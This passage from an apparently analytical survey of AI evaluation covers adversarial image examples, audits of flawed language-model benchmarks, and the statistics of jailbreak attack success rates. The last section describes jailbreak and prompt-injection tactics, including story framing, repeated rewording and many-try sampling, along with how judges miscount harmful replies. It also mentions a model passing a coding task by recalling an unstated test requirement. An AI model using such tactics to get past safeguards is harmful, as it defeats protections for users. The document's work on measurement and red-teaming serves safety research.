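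Zhou and Firestone argue that such images exploit a distinction that the networks have no way to express. A cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog, but a classifier has to give the same answer in both cases. This is a good reason not to conclude that the network mistook a pattern for a volcano. Its high confidence is also only relative to the other labels on the list, as with CLIP's captions.

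The forced choice explains why the networks named an object at all, but not why AlexNet gave one label so much more confidence than the others. It gave "volcano" more than 99% confidence, although its possible labels included lighters and table lamps, whereas people with only four options could hardly choose between them. In a further experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used images on which at least nine of ten networks agreed. Two networks picked at random gave the same label more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time when the alternatives were similar. The networks' agreement on particular labels shows a real difference from human vision.

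### Do the same changes affect people?

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could detect the finest perturbations, perhaps because of the limits of human eyesight. Two studies found that perturbations of photographs do influence people, though much less than they influence networks.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each. They altered some of the pictures with perturbations computed to fool ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred in the way the eye blurs it. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 on the 0–255 scale, which is enough to notice. People made more mistakes with these pictures than with unaltered ones. In most comparisons, they also did worse than with control pictures, to which the experimenters had added the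 same perturbation upside down.

One part of the experiment deliberately used a badly posed question. People might see an airplane altered to resemble a dog and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Both answers were wrong, so recognizing the airplane couldn't help, and any preference for "dog" had to come from the alteration. People chose the targeted animal or vegetable more often than chance in all three groups of pictures.

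*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports new experiments with no time limit and much smaller perturbations. Its first experiment, with brief viewing, appears to reuse the data from the 38 people. In one of the new experiments, people saw two copies of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, altered towards different categories. They then chose the copy that looked more like a named category, such as a cat. With perturbations limited to 2, people chose the copy altered towards the named category 52% of the time. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

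The small effect on people supports the idea that perturbations contain some real information about the target category, but it doesn't make the network's error more reasonable. People made relatively few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them directly what an altered photograph showed, even at a perturbation limit of 16. They gave the faint evidence a little weight when they had no other evidence, and almost none when they could see the object.

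### When the change alters the right answer

Every robustness score depends on the assumption that the altered picture still belongs to the original category, which Elsayed and colleagues state openly. The tester compares the model's answer with the label of the unaltered picture and doesn't ask anyone to label the altered one. If the alteration has turned a cat into a dog, "dog" is the right answer, but the test records it as a failure.

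This can happen even within common limits. Elsayed and colleagues describe a cat photograph that already looked somewhat like a dog. Altering it within a limit of 8 made it look more like a dog, even to someone with time to study it. They left this picture out of their experiment and note that typical altered pictures didn't fool people who had unlimited time.

If the test allows large enough alterations, no classifier can pass it. Suppose the limit is ε, and pictures x₁ and x₂ have different labels but are no more than 2ε apart. Their midpoint, (x₁ + x₂)/2, is within ε of both, so the test requires the classifier to give it both labels. For handwritten digits with intensities from 0 to 1, an L∞ limit of 0.5 allows an attacker to turn any digit into the same uniform grey square. With a limit of 0.4, an attacker can dim a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black background to 0.4, which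 is enough to fade one digit and sketch in part of another.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is a practical problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits within the permitted limits until people read a different digit. Some of the networks they tested came with a mathematical proof that no change within those limits could alter their answer. As the proof guaranteed, those networks still gave the original digit, which was now wrong. This is called an invariance-based attack because it exploits a model's failure to change its answer when it should.

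A robustness test with such a limit counts these wrong answers as correct, much as ImageNet scoring counts an answer as correct when it matches a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues also found that defences against ordinary perturbations made models more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks, so improving the score can make the model worse.

This objection is weak against the results for small perturbations. If people still recognise nearly all the photographs at a perturbation limit of 16, changed labels can't explain why an ordinary network gets more than 99% of its pictures wrong at a limit of 8.

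### A cat with an elephant's skin

A picture can also give strong evidence for two answers at once. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used software to combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. Their best-known picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted such pictures into 16 categories. When they named one of the two objects, people chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time, and a ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time.

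Many researchers have taken this as evidence that networks don't recognise objects by their shape. But "elephant" isn't a wrong answer in the way that "frog" is wrong for a slightly altered dog, because no real animal looks like this and the picture has no true category. Geirhos and colleagues told the people in their experiment that there was no right or wrong answer. They were measuring a preference between two cues:

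shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape-bias formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, one network names the shape 20 times and the texture 60 times, while another names the shape once and the texture three times. Both have a shape bias of 25%, although the second network named neither in 96 of the pictures. A low score shows only that a network named the texture more often than the shape when the two conflicted, and the network may still be able to use shape.

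The preference may still be useful for comparing models. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two networks with almost equal accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%) but different shape biases (41.7% and 46.9%). They used each network to alter photographs towards a category such as "cat", and people tended to find the alterations from the network with the higher shape bias more cat-like. Those alterations also followed the edges of objects more closely. The two networks had different designs, however, so shape bias may not be the cause of these differences.

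Burgert, Stoll and colleagues avoided the conflict in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025). They suppressed shape, texture or colour in ordinary pictures and measured how much accuracy fell, so each picture kept a single correct answer. Networks of the type that Geirhos and colleagues had tested depended mainly on local shape, the outlines of small parts of an object. Models for medical images relied more on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

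## How many of language models' recorded errors are real?

Estimates range from about 5% to about 90%, depending on the test, the model and how reviewers chose what to check. The lowest comes from an audit of physics benchmarks, in which reviewers blamed the model for 12 of 250 answers marked wrong. The high estimates come from audits in which reviewers corrected the questions and most of the failures remained.

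### The physics audit

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a Yale-led team, published an audit of six physics benchmarks. They had noticed that leading models scored poorly on these tests, although physicists who used the models at work found them capable. Three of the benchmarks, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, consist mostly of exercises and exam-style problems. Experts wrote new questions for the other three. CMT-Benchmark covers condensed matter theory, CritPt covers research-level physics, and HLE-Physics is the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions.

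For four of the benchmarks, the team reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. The model got one attempt at each question in PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, and up to five in HLE-Physics and PHYBench, where a question went to review only if the grader rejected every attempt. This left 250 of 502 questions to review. Physics PhD students read each one with its answer key, a rejected answer and an AI model's preliminary assessment, then labelled the failure a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error.

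For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, specialists reviewed questions regardless of how the model had answered. The team asked them to outline their own approach before reading the answer key. CritPt's key is not public, so its reviewers worked out the answers themselves.

| Benchmark | Questions | Reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 failures | 86 | 4 | 8 |
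| PHYBench | 100 | 56 failures | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 failures | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 failures | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | all 50 | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 70 | 56 | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | 622 | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 total cases, 63% are benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors. But only the cases from the first four benchmarks are recorded failures. For CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the team had no original verdicts on individual questions, so it counted every defective question, even if the model's answer matched the key, and couldn't count grader errors. Of the 250 recorded failures, 57% are benchmark errors, 38% grader errors and 5% model errors.

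In 34 of the 56 cases where two reviewers disagreed, they differed only over whether the question or the grader was at fault. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other didn't. Even if all 22 were model errors and none of them was already among the 12, the model would be to blame for 34 of the 250, or 14%. This estimate isn't conclusive, because 54 failures had only one reviewer, and the AI assessment may have influenced everyone who read it.

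### Two questions worked through

The rope question from the first section shows how mechanical a grader error can be. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth table, a rope holds them together, and a fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top ball to each lower ball makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √6/3 and whose sine is √3/3. If N is the force between the top ball and each lower one, and T is the tension in the rope:

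upward forces on the top ball: 3N × √6/3 = P, so N = P/√6

outward push on each lower ball: N × √3/3 = P/(3√2)

inward pull of the rope on each lower ball: 2T × cos 30° = √3 T

T = P/(3√6) = √6P/18 ≈ 0.136P

GPT-5.6-Sol gave the first form, and the answer key has the second. PHYBench's grader rejected the answer because the grader counts the edits needed to turn one formula into the other. Substituting any number for P would have shown that the two formulas agree.

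PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which both grade by fixed rules, account for 88 of the 95 grader errors. One rejected PRISM-Physics answer, about a diver slowing down in water, differs from the answer key only in trivial ways, such as writing x(t) for x. UGPhysics had three grader errors, probably because an AI model helps its grader recognise equivalent answers.

The CritPt question about interacting spins, also from the first section, is a benchmark error. It concerns the Kitaev model on a small lattice and asks how many lowest-energy states there are, how many of them belong to a particular class, and what their energy is to three decimal places. The two conventions for the missing energy formula use Pauli matrices, σ, and spin operators, S = σ/2:

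−Σ S_i S_j = −Σ (σ_i/2)(σ_j/2) = −¼ Σ σ_i σ_j

An energy of −8 in the first convention is therefore −2 in the second. Every energy changes by the same factor of four, so the number of lowest-energy states stays the same, but the energy itself depends on the convention. The reviewer fixed the question by writing out the formula with Pauli matrices, which didn't make the physics any easier.

Correcting a flawed question sometimes changes its right answer. One CMT-Benchmark question listed four statements about a model of a magnet and asked which were true. The answer key listed (a) and (c), while GPT-5.6-Sol chose (a) and (b). The reviewer found that two of the statements depended on unstated assumptions and that (c) used the wrong measure of correlation. In the corrected version, (a), (b) and (c) are all true, and the model chose all three.

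### What the corrected scores measure

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit. The team had dropped the 86 defective questions, which left 116 of 202. Multiplying each score by the number of questions gives the average number of correct answers in one run through the test:

| Benchmark | Score before | Correct answers before | Score after | Correct answers after |
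|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 95.5 of 202 | 78.7% | 91.2 of 116 |
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 26.5 of 100 | 90.2% | 78.5 of 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 13.0 of 100 | 94.6% | 70.0 of 74 |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 83.0 of 100 | 92.1% | 75.5 of 82 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 30.5 of 50 | 87.2% | 42.7 of 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 22.6 of 70 | 87.5% | 47.3 of 54 |

On HLE-Physics the model got slightly fewer correct answers after the audit than before, so its score rose only because there were fewer questions. Dropping a question that has no right answer is reasonable, but the team looked for such questions only among the model's failures. The model had already been given credit for 104 of the 116 questions that remained. If the team had repaired the 86 questions it dropped, the model's score on all 202 could have been anywhere from 45%, if it failed all 86, to 88%, if it answered them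 all correctly.

The large rises on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics are real gains in correct answers and come mainly from better grading. CMT-Benchmark gives the best evidence about bad questions, because specialists reviewed all 50 questions and the same grader was used before and after. They repaired 29 questions and dropped only one. The model's average number of failures fell from 19.5 to about 6. By this measure, bad questions explain about two-thirds of the failures, and the other third are real.

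CritPt is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed questions before anyone had repaired them, so most of the rise comes from the new answers and grading. Outsiders can't check whether the official key is wrong, the official grader is too strict or the new grading is too lenient. The reviewers could also use AI tools, which may have made their answers more like the models' answers. Still, even if the model had failed all 14 unreviewed questions, it would have scored 66% overall, twice the official score.

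Weaker models gained less. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized open model, rose from 24.3% to 38.8% on HLE-Physics, so it still failed most of the questions that remained after the audit.

### Why checking only the failures favours the model

An audit that reviews only answers marked wrong is one-sided. Suppose that a test has N questions and marks R answers right, that it wrongly rejected u answers and that it wrongly accepted v:

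corrected score = (R + u − v) / N

An audit that reviews only a model's recorded failures can find correct answers that were marked wrong, but it misses wrong answers that were marked correct, so it can only raise the score. The new ImageNet labels overturned about as many of EVA-02's successes as failures, so its score stayed at about 90%. If the annotators had reviewed only its failures, they would have reported 95.8%.

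Published corrections to language-model scores often recheck only the answers marked wrong. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) describes an AI judge that reread only the answers official graders had rejected. On ST-VQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, it accepted 28–48% of them, raising scores by 7.5 to 10.8 points. But *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) reports that automatic graders also accept wrong answers, which this kind of check would miss. Small differences in how graders read replies can also change the score. In one benchmark, some scoring programs took the first option letter in a reply as the answer and others took the last, so the same replies scored either 68.9% or 78.4%.

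Models also get credit on defective questions. In SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, Vendrow and colleagues removed or relabelled 30 of 300 questions. The average number of failures fell by about 14, from 18.8 to 4.3, so the models had matched the original answer key on roughly half of the 30. They may have memorised some of those answers. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, reviewed a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects and found that models did at least as well on the defective questions in law and formal logic as on the sound ones. They suggest that the models had seen those questions in training.

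Coding tests give clearer evidence of memorisation. Each task in SWE-bench Verified describes a problem in a real software project, and hidden tests check whether the model's code change solves it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only" that the task never mentioned. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the software's release notes. This pass is poor evidence of coding ability, and a review of failures would have missed it.

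A later report, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587. Only 482 tasks were sound by the engineers' count, so at least 105 of the passes were on tasks the engineers judged broken. Some of those tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. For the rest, the model may have remembered the solution or guessed what the tests required, or the reviewers may have been wrong to call the task broken.

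Choosing suspicious items for review also inflates the measured defect rate. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes a check of labels that record which of two AI replies people preferred. An AI judge considered the label wrong in 31.5% of the pairs flagged by software, but in only 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. The standard for confirming an error mattered even more. One model confirmed 191 errors, but all three models agreed on only 38.

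*From Small to Large* (2026) reports a fairer design, although the auditor was an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. The auditor reviewed 612 medical questions: 445 on which four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 chosen at random from those all twelve had answered correctly. It received the questions in shuffled order, without the models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before judging the answer key. After a second check, 125 questions remained flagged. Removing them raised every model's score by only two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

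### How other audits compare

Gema and colleagues give the best estimate of how common defective questions are in an ordinary test, because they chose questions without regard to the models' answers. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They found that more than 9% of the sample was defective, and the team estimated 6.49% for the whole test after weighting the subjects by size. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were defective, and leaving these out raised one Llama model's score from 57% to 93%.

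*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, gives a similar overall figure. The model's developers had three AI models review suspect items from 15 Arabic test sets and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across the test sets and was highest for a medical test.

Humanity's Last Exam has far more defects. Its makers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, a filter much like those used for the hard image sets. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research tools, compared the chemistry and biology answers with published studies. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% were wrong or misleading, and the experts who vetted the original questions spent only a few minutes on each. Scale AI, which helped make the test, later ran its own check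 and estimated the error rate at 18%.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They passed 668 as sound, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scoring. We can estimate how many changed the question or the answer from GPT-5.2's scores, which rose 38.04 points on the text-only questions with such changes and 9.95 points on all text-only questions. If its results on the rest stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only set (9.95/38.04).

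Models still failed about half of the changed questions after the corrections. GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on them, and the other models with reported scores reached 43% to 50%. Across all the text-only questions, the corrections removed only 11–15% of the models' failures. In the HLE-Physics audit, by contrast, reviewers blamed the question or the grader for 92% of failures. GPT-5.6-Sol is a newer and stronger model, which accounts for part of the gap. The counting methods also differ. Ansari and colleagues attribute every failure on a defective question to the defect, whereas a score in HLE-Verified rises only if the model matches the corrected key. Zhai and colleagues also labelled most of the doubtful physics questions uncertain instead of repairing them.

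Zhai and colleagues' corrections are sometimes debatable. One question is about a method in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each word. The task is to say how often the second model accepts a word when the two models are identical. The original answer was that it doesn't always accept, because computers round numbers slightly differently in the two steps. They changed the answer to always, which is right in theory. But the original answer describes what happens on real hardware, so the question may be ambiguous rather than the original answer wrong.

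SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had the most damaging faults. In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 263 defects in SciCode's 65 problems, and 192 of these made the tests reject correct programs. For example, one test required agreement so exact that any correct program would fail because of ordinary rounding, and another required a particular sequence of random numbers. Recognising about 78% of the 192 defects required knowledge of the physics or mathematics.

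A flaw in one step of a SciCode problem can make a model fail the whole problem, because the model gets credit only if it passes every step. With five independent steps, a model that passes each one 60% of the time solves about 8% of problems (0.6⁵), while one that passes each 95% of the time solves 77%. After the corrections, twelve models' scores rose from 45–60% to 84–98% on single steps and from 9–27% to 69–92% on whole problems. Hu and colleagues also tightened eight tests that had been too lenient, so not every correction favored the models. But all the reviewers were also authors on the paper, and no outsider has checked their corrections blind.

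OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified was narrower, covering 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the task description never gave that name. Three engineers had already vetted each of the 500 tasks in 2024 to remove such problems.

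In the table below, a failure counts as explained if reviewers blamed the question or the grader, or if it disappeared when they corrected the test.

| Test | What reviewers checked | Share of items defective | Share of failures explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 random questions | 6.5% | not measured |
| 15 Arabic test sets | suspect items among 69,168 | 5.3% | not measured |
| SVAMP | any of 300 questions that a model missed | at least 10% | 77% |
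| Winograd (pronoun questions) | any of 200 questions that a model missed | at least 2.5% | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | text-only questions | 29% or 18% | not measured |
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | all 2,500 questions | about 26% of text-only questions | 11–15% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 failures among 202 questions | at least 43% | 92% |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 questions | 60% | about two-thirds |
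| CritPt | 56 of 70 questions | 38% | unknown |
| SciCode | all 65 problems | 54% of steps | 68–96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 tasks | at least 16% | 59% of the 138 tasks |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 suspect tasks among 731 | 27% or 34% | not measured |

Averaging SVAMP's 10% and 77% to get 43.5% would be meaningless, because they are shares of different things. The 10% is the share of its questions that are defective, which is the same whichever model is tested. The 77% is the share of failures that involve bad questions, and it would be higher for a stronger model.

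Averaging the defect rates is little better, because three rows cover overlapping parts of Humanity's Last Exam and several give only a minimum, as reviewers didn't look at every question. Researchers also tend to audit tests they already distrust, as the physics team did, so the table probably overstates how common defects are in benchmarks generally.

In *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort by cause 5,808 wrong answers that three Korean models had given to Korean exam and culture questions. On questions that need only recall, it attributed 69.8% of the failures to faulty knowledge and 21.1% to misapplied knowledge. That leaves about 9% for unusable replies and defective questions combined. This figure may be too low, because GPT-5.4 compared the answers with solutions it had written to fit the official key, which would make errors in the key hard to detect.

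### The errors that remained

After the physics corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 of the 462 remaining questions. Often it did the physics correctly but answered a slightly different question, as with the symmetry factors in the first section. In a problem about light passing through two slits, it used the wavelength in all four attempts, although the instructions were to leave it out.

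In other cases the model overlooked a possibility that the question allowed. For example, it accepted a claim that a material is superconducting, although the question allowed a setting where electrons can't move between sites. It also used correct principles where they don't apply. When asked about a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a rule about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points. The rule describes all the fragments at one moment, but they can land at different times.

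Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in scientific programming. One SciCode problem specifies an unusual version of a standard method, and three leading models replaced it with the textbook version. They used the specified version when background notes repeated the equations next to the programming step. The instruction was clear in both cases, so the replacement was a model error. Even on the corrected test, GPT-5.5's score on whole problems fell from 90.6% with such notes to 65.6% without them.

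High scores on corrected questions don't show that a model can do research either. Ansari and colleagues also gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents didn't fully solve any of them.

Besides relabelling questions, Vendrow and colleagues tested suspected weaknesses on new ones. While reviewing failures from early 2025, they noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. For example, it calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses but answered 738. The team wrote more problems of this kind, and the model made the same mistake 20% of the time when the right answer was a prime number. When asked which of two events happened second, three other models chose the first event on more than 85% of new questions.

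## When does an attack success rate say anything about safety?

An attack success rate depends on the test as much as on the model. In one 2026 experiment, the same attack on the same three models scored 96.0% with one way of judging the replies and 2.7% with another. Rates can still be good evidence about safety if the requests are really harmful, the judge makes few mistakes and the models being compared faced the same conditions. A single harmful reply that someone has checked is also evidence, even if the rate is unreliable.

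### How testers compute the rate

Red teaming means probing an AI system for harmful or unwanted behaviour. One common form is jailbreaking, in which a tester tries to get a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The tester takes a list of harmful requests, disguises or rewords each one, and sends it to the model, often many times. A judge then decides whether each reply counts as harmful. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model.

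The tester also needs a rule for combining the attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) write the usual one roughly like this:

attack success rate = (number of requests i with J(q_i, y_it) = 1 for at least one attempt t ≤ K) / n

Here q_i is the i-th request, y_it is the model's reply to it on attempt t, and K is the largest number of attempts allowed. J is the judge's verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and n is the number of requests. Despite its name, the rate is a share of requests, not attacks. If a tester sends 50 requests 100 times each and the judge flags one reply to each request, the rate is 100%, although 99% of the attempts failed.

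### What should the rate estimate?

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) ask in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when two attack success rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of α, the unknown probability that an attack succeeds. This probability is defined only once the tester has specified success criteria, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions. The criteria determine which replies count as harmful, and the distribution determines which harmful requests matter and how often each comes up. The conditions cover what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and how many tries are allowed. In the test itself, a judge stands in for the criteria and a list of requests stands in for the distribution.

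A fair comparison needs what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, meaning that the two values of α are worth comparing. A doctor wouldn't compare the share of patients alive after two years on a new drug with the share alive after three years on the old one. The comparison also needs measurement validity, meaning that each rate accurately estimates its own α. This is close to the construct validity discussed in the first section. A precise definition isn't enough because, as they point out, a tester could define a harmful reply as one containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly.

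### More attempts, higher rates

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁹²).

In 2023, Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack, which varied the settings of the model Llama 2, was more effective than an established one, but they gave theirs far more tries. Its 89% success rate was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the established attack's 31% on one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found that most settings hardly changed the success rate of a single try, which stayed near 20%. The rate rose when many tries were combined with settings that made the replies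 more varied.

They also measured how often repetition alone would produce a harmful reply. They sent 160 requests to a small version of Llama 2, 50 times each, without any attack, and the judge flagged at least one reply for 83% of the requests. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had tested 17 attacks on this model with the same requests and about 50 tries each. The best attack scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable because the two teams used different judges. Still, Chu and colleagues sent each plain request only once for their baseline, which came to 31% and made the attacks look far more powerful than they may have been.

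Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack that sets the request in a story had a 32% success rate with one reply per request, and an attack that repeatedly rewords the request had a 64% success rate with up to 25. When each was allowed at most five replies, the story attack scored 66% and the rewording attack 16%. The lower limit also gave the rewording attack fewer starting points, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

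The formula can't convert a rate for one attempt into a rate for a hundred, because real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions reach a model in place of, or alongside, the user's:

| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if every attempt had the same 4.7% chance |
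|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

This is probably because attacks succeed easily on some targets and almost never on others, so later attempts mostly fail on the targets where earlier ones failed.

An attack success rate also depends on where the attack takes place. VentureBeat reported that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, and on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, web pages or files. A single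 attack success rate for either model therefore applies to only one setting, even if the setting isn't mentioned.

A determined attacker can ask again, so a success rate for 100 tries may describe that person's chances better than a rate for one. The tester has to state the number of tries and use the same number for both sides of a comparison. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, defines its figures for chemical and biological misuse as the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical misuse, the rates are 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, or 26%, succeeded at least once. A company worried about persistent attackers needs the rate per participant as well as the rate per attempt.

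### Requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the plain requests succeeded on the first try, and the rate was as high as 94% in some categories. Either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found harmless ones, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

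They then compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, seven were borderline, and two clearly broke no rule. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in this category as a sign that OpenAI's models did not follow the company's prohibition.

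Most of the ten requests are also badly posed because they begin with "Can you" or "Could you". One asks whether the model can generate policy proposals for a candidate but names neither the candidate nor a subject. A reply of "yes, what are the main issues?" says that the model can do the task but contains no campaign material. Llama 3's reply did ask for more information. Another request mentions "campaign materials" but not politics, so it could reasonably be read as a marketing request.

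Chouldechova and colleagues all work at Microsoft, which sells AI systems, and another reader might classify some of the seven borderline cases differently. But they give their reasons for how they classified each request, and a category with one clear violation in ten can't support a claim that models often break the policy.

The choice of requests also undermines comparisons between kinds of harm. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a model may seem more vulnerable on adult content only because that test was easier to "fail".

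A test made up only of harmful requests would also give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This balance is particularly hard to judge in computer security, where the same tool can protect a network or break into it. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, note that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. They recommend scoring the request separately from the reply and counting the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure.

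### How a judge's errors change the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Suppose that the model gives one reply per request and that a share α of the replies are harmful. The judge flags TPR × α of all replies correctly. The other replies, a share 1 − α, are harmless, and the judge flags FPR × (1 − α) by mistake. Together:

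expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In the table, each system gives 100 replies, half of them harmful:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 8 | 15 |
| Reported attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
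| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |

The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, yet system B looks 14 points less safe. Using the same judge for every system therefore does not guarantee a fair comparison. MLCommons, an industry group, relies on "identical evaluators" for "strict comparability" in its jailbreak benchmark, which measures how much a system's safety score falls under attack. This works only if the judge errs at similar rates on replies given with and without an attack.

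Judges err differently on different models. Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose results Chouldechova and colleagues cite, used two judges to score one attack on two Claude models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, so which model looked safer depended on the judge. The researchers also noticed that an older model, Claude 2.1, had a distinctive way of replying safely that both judges often misclassified as harmful.

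False positives distort the attack success rate most when a model is nearly safe. If 1% of a model's replies are harmful and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05, the expected measured rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%. More than four-fifths of the recorded failures would be judge errors. Repeated attempts make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that, with 50 harmless replies per request, a judge with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successful attacks.

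A tester who knows both error rates can solve the equation for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

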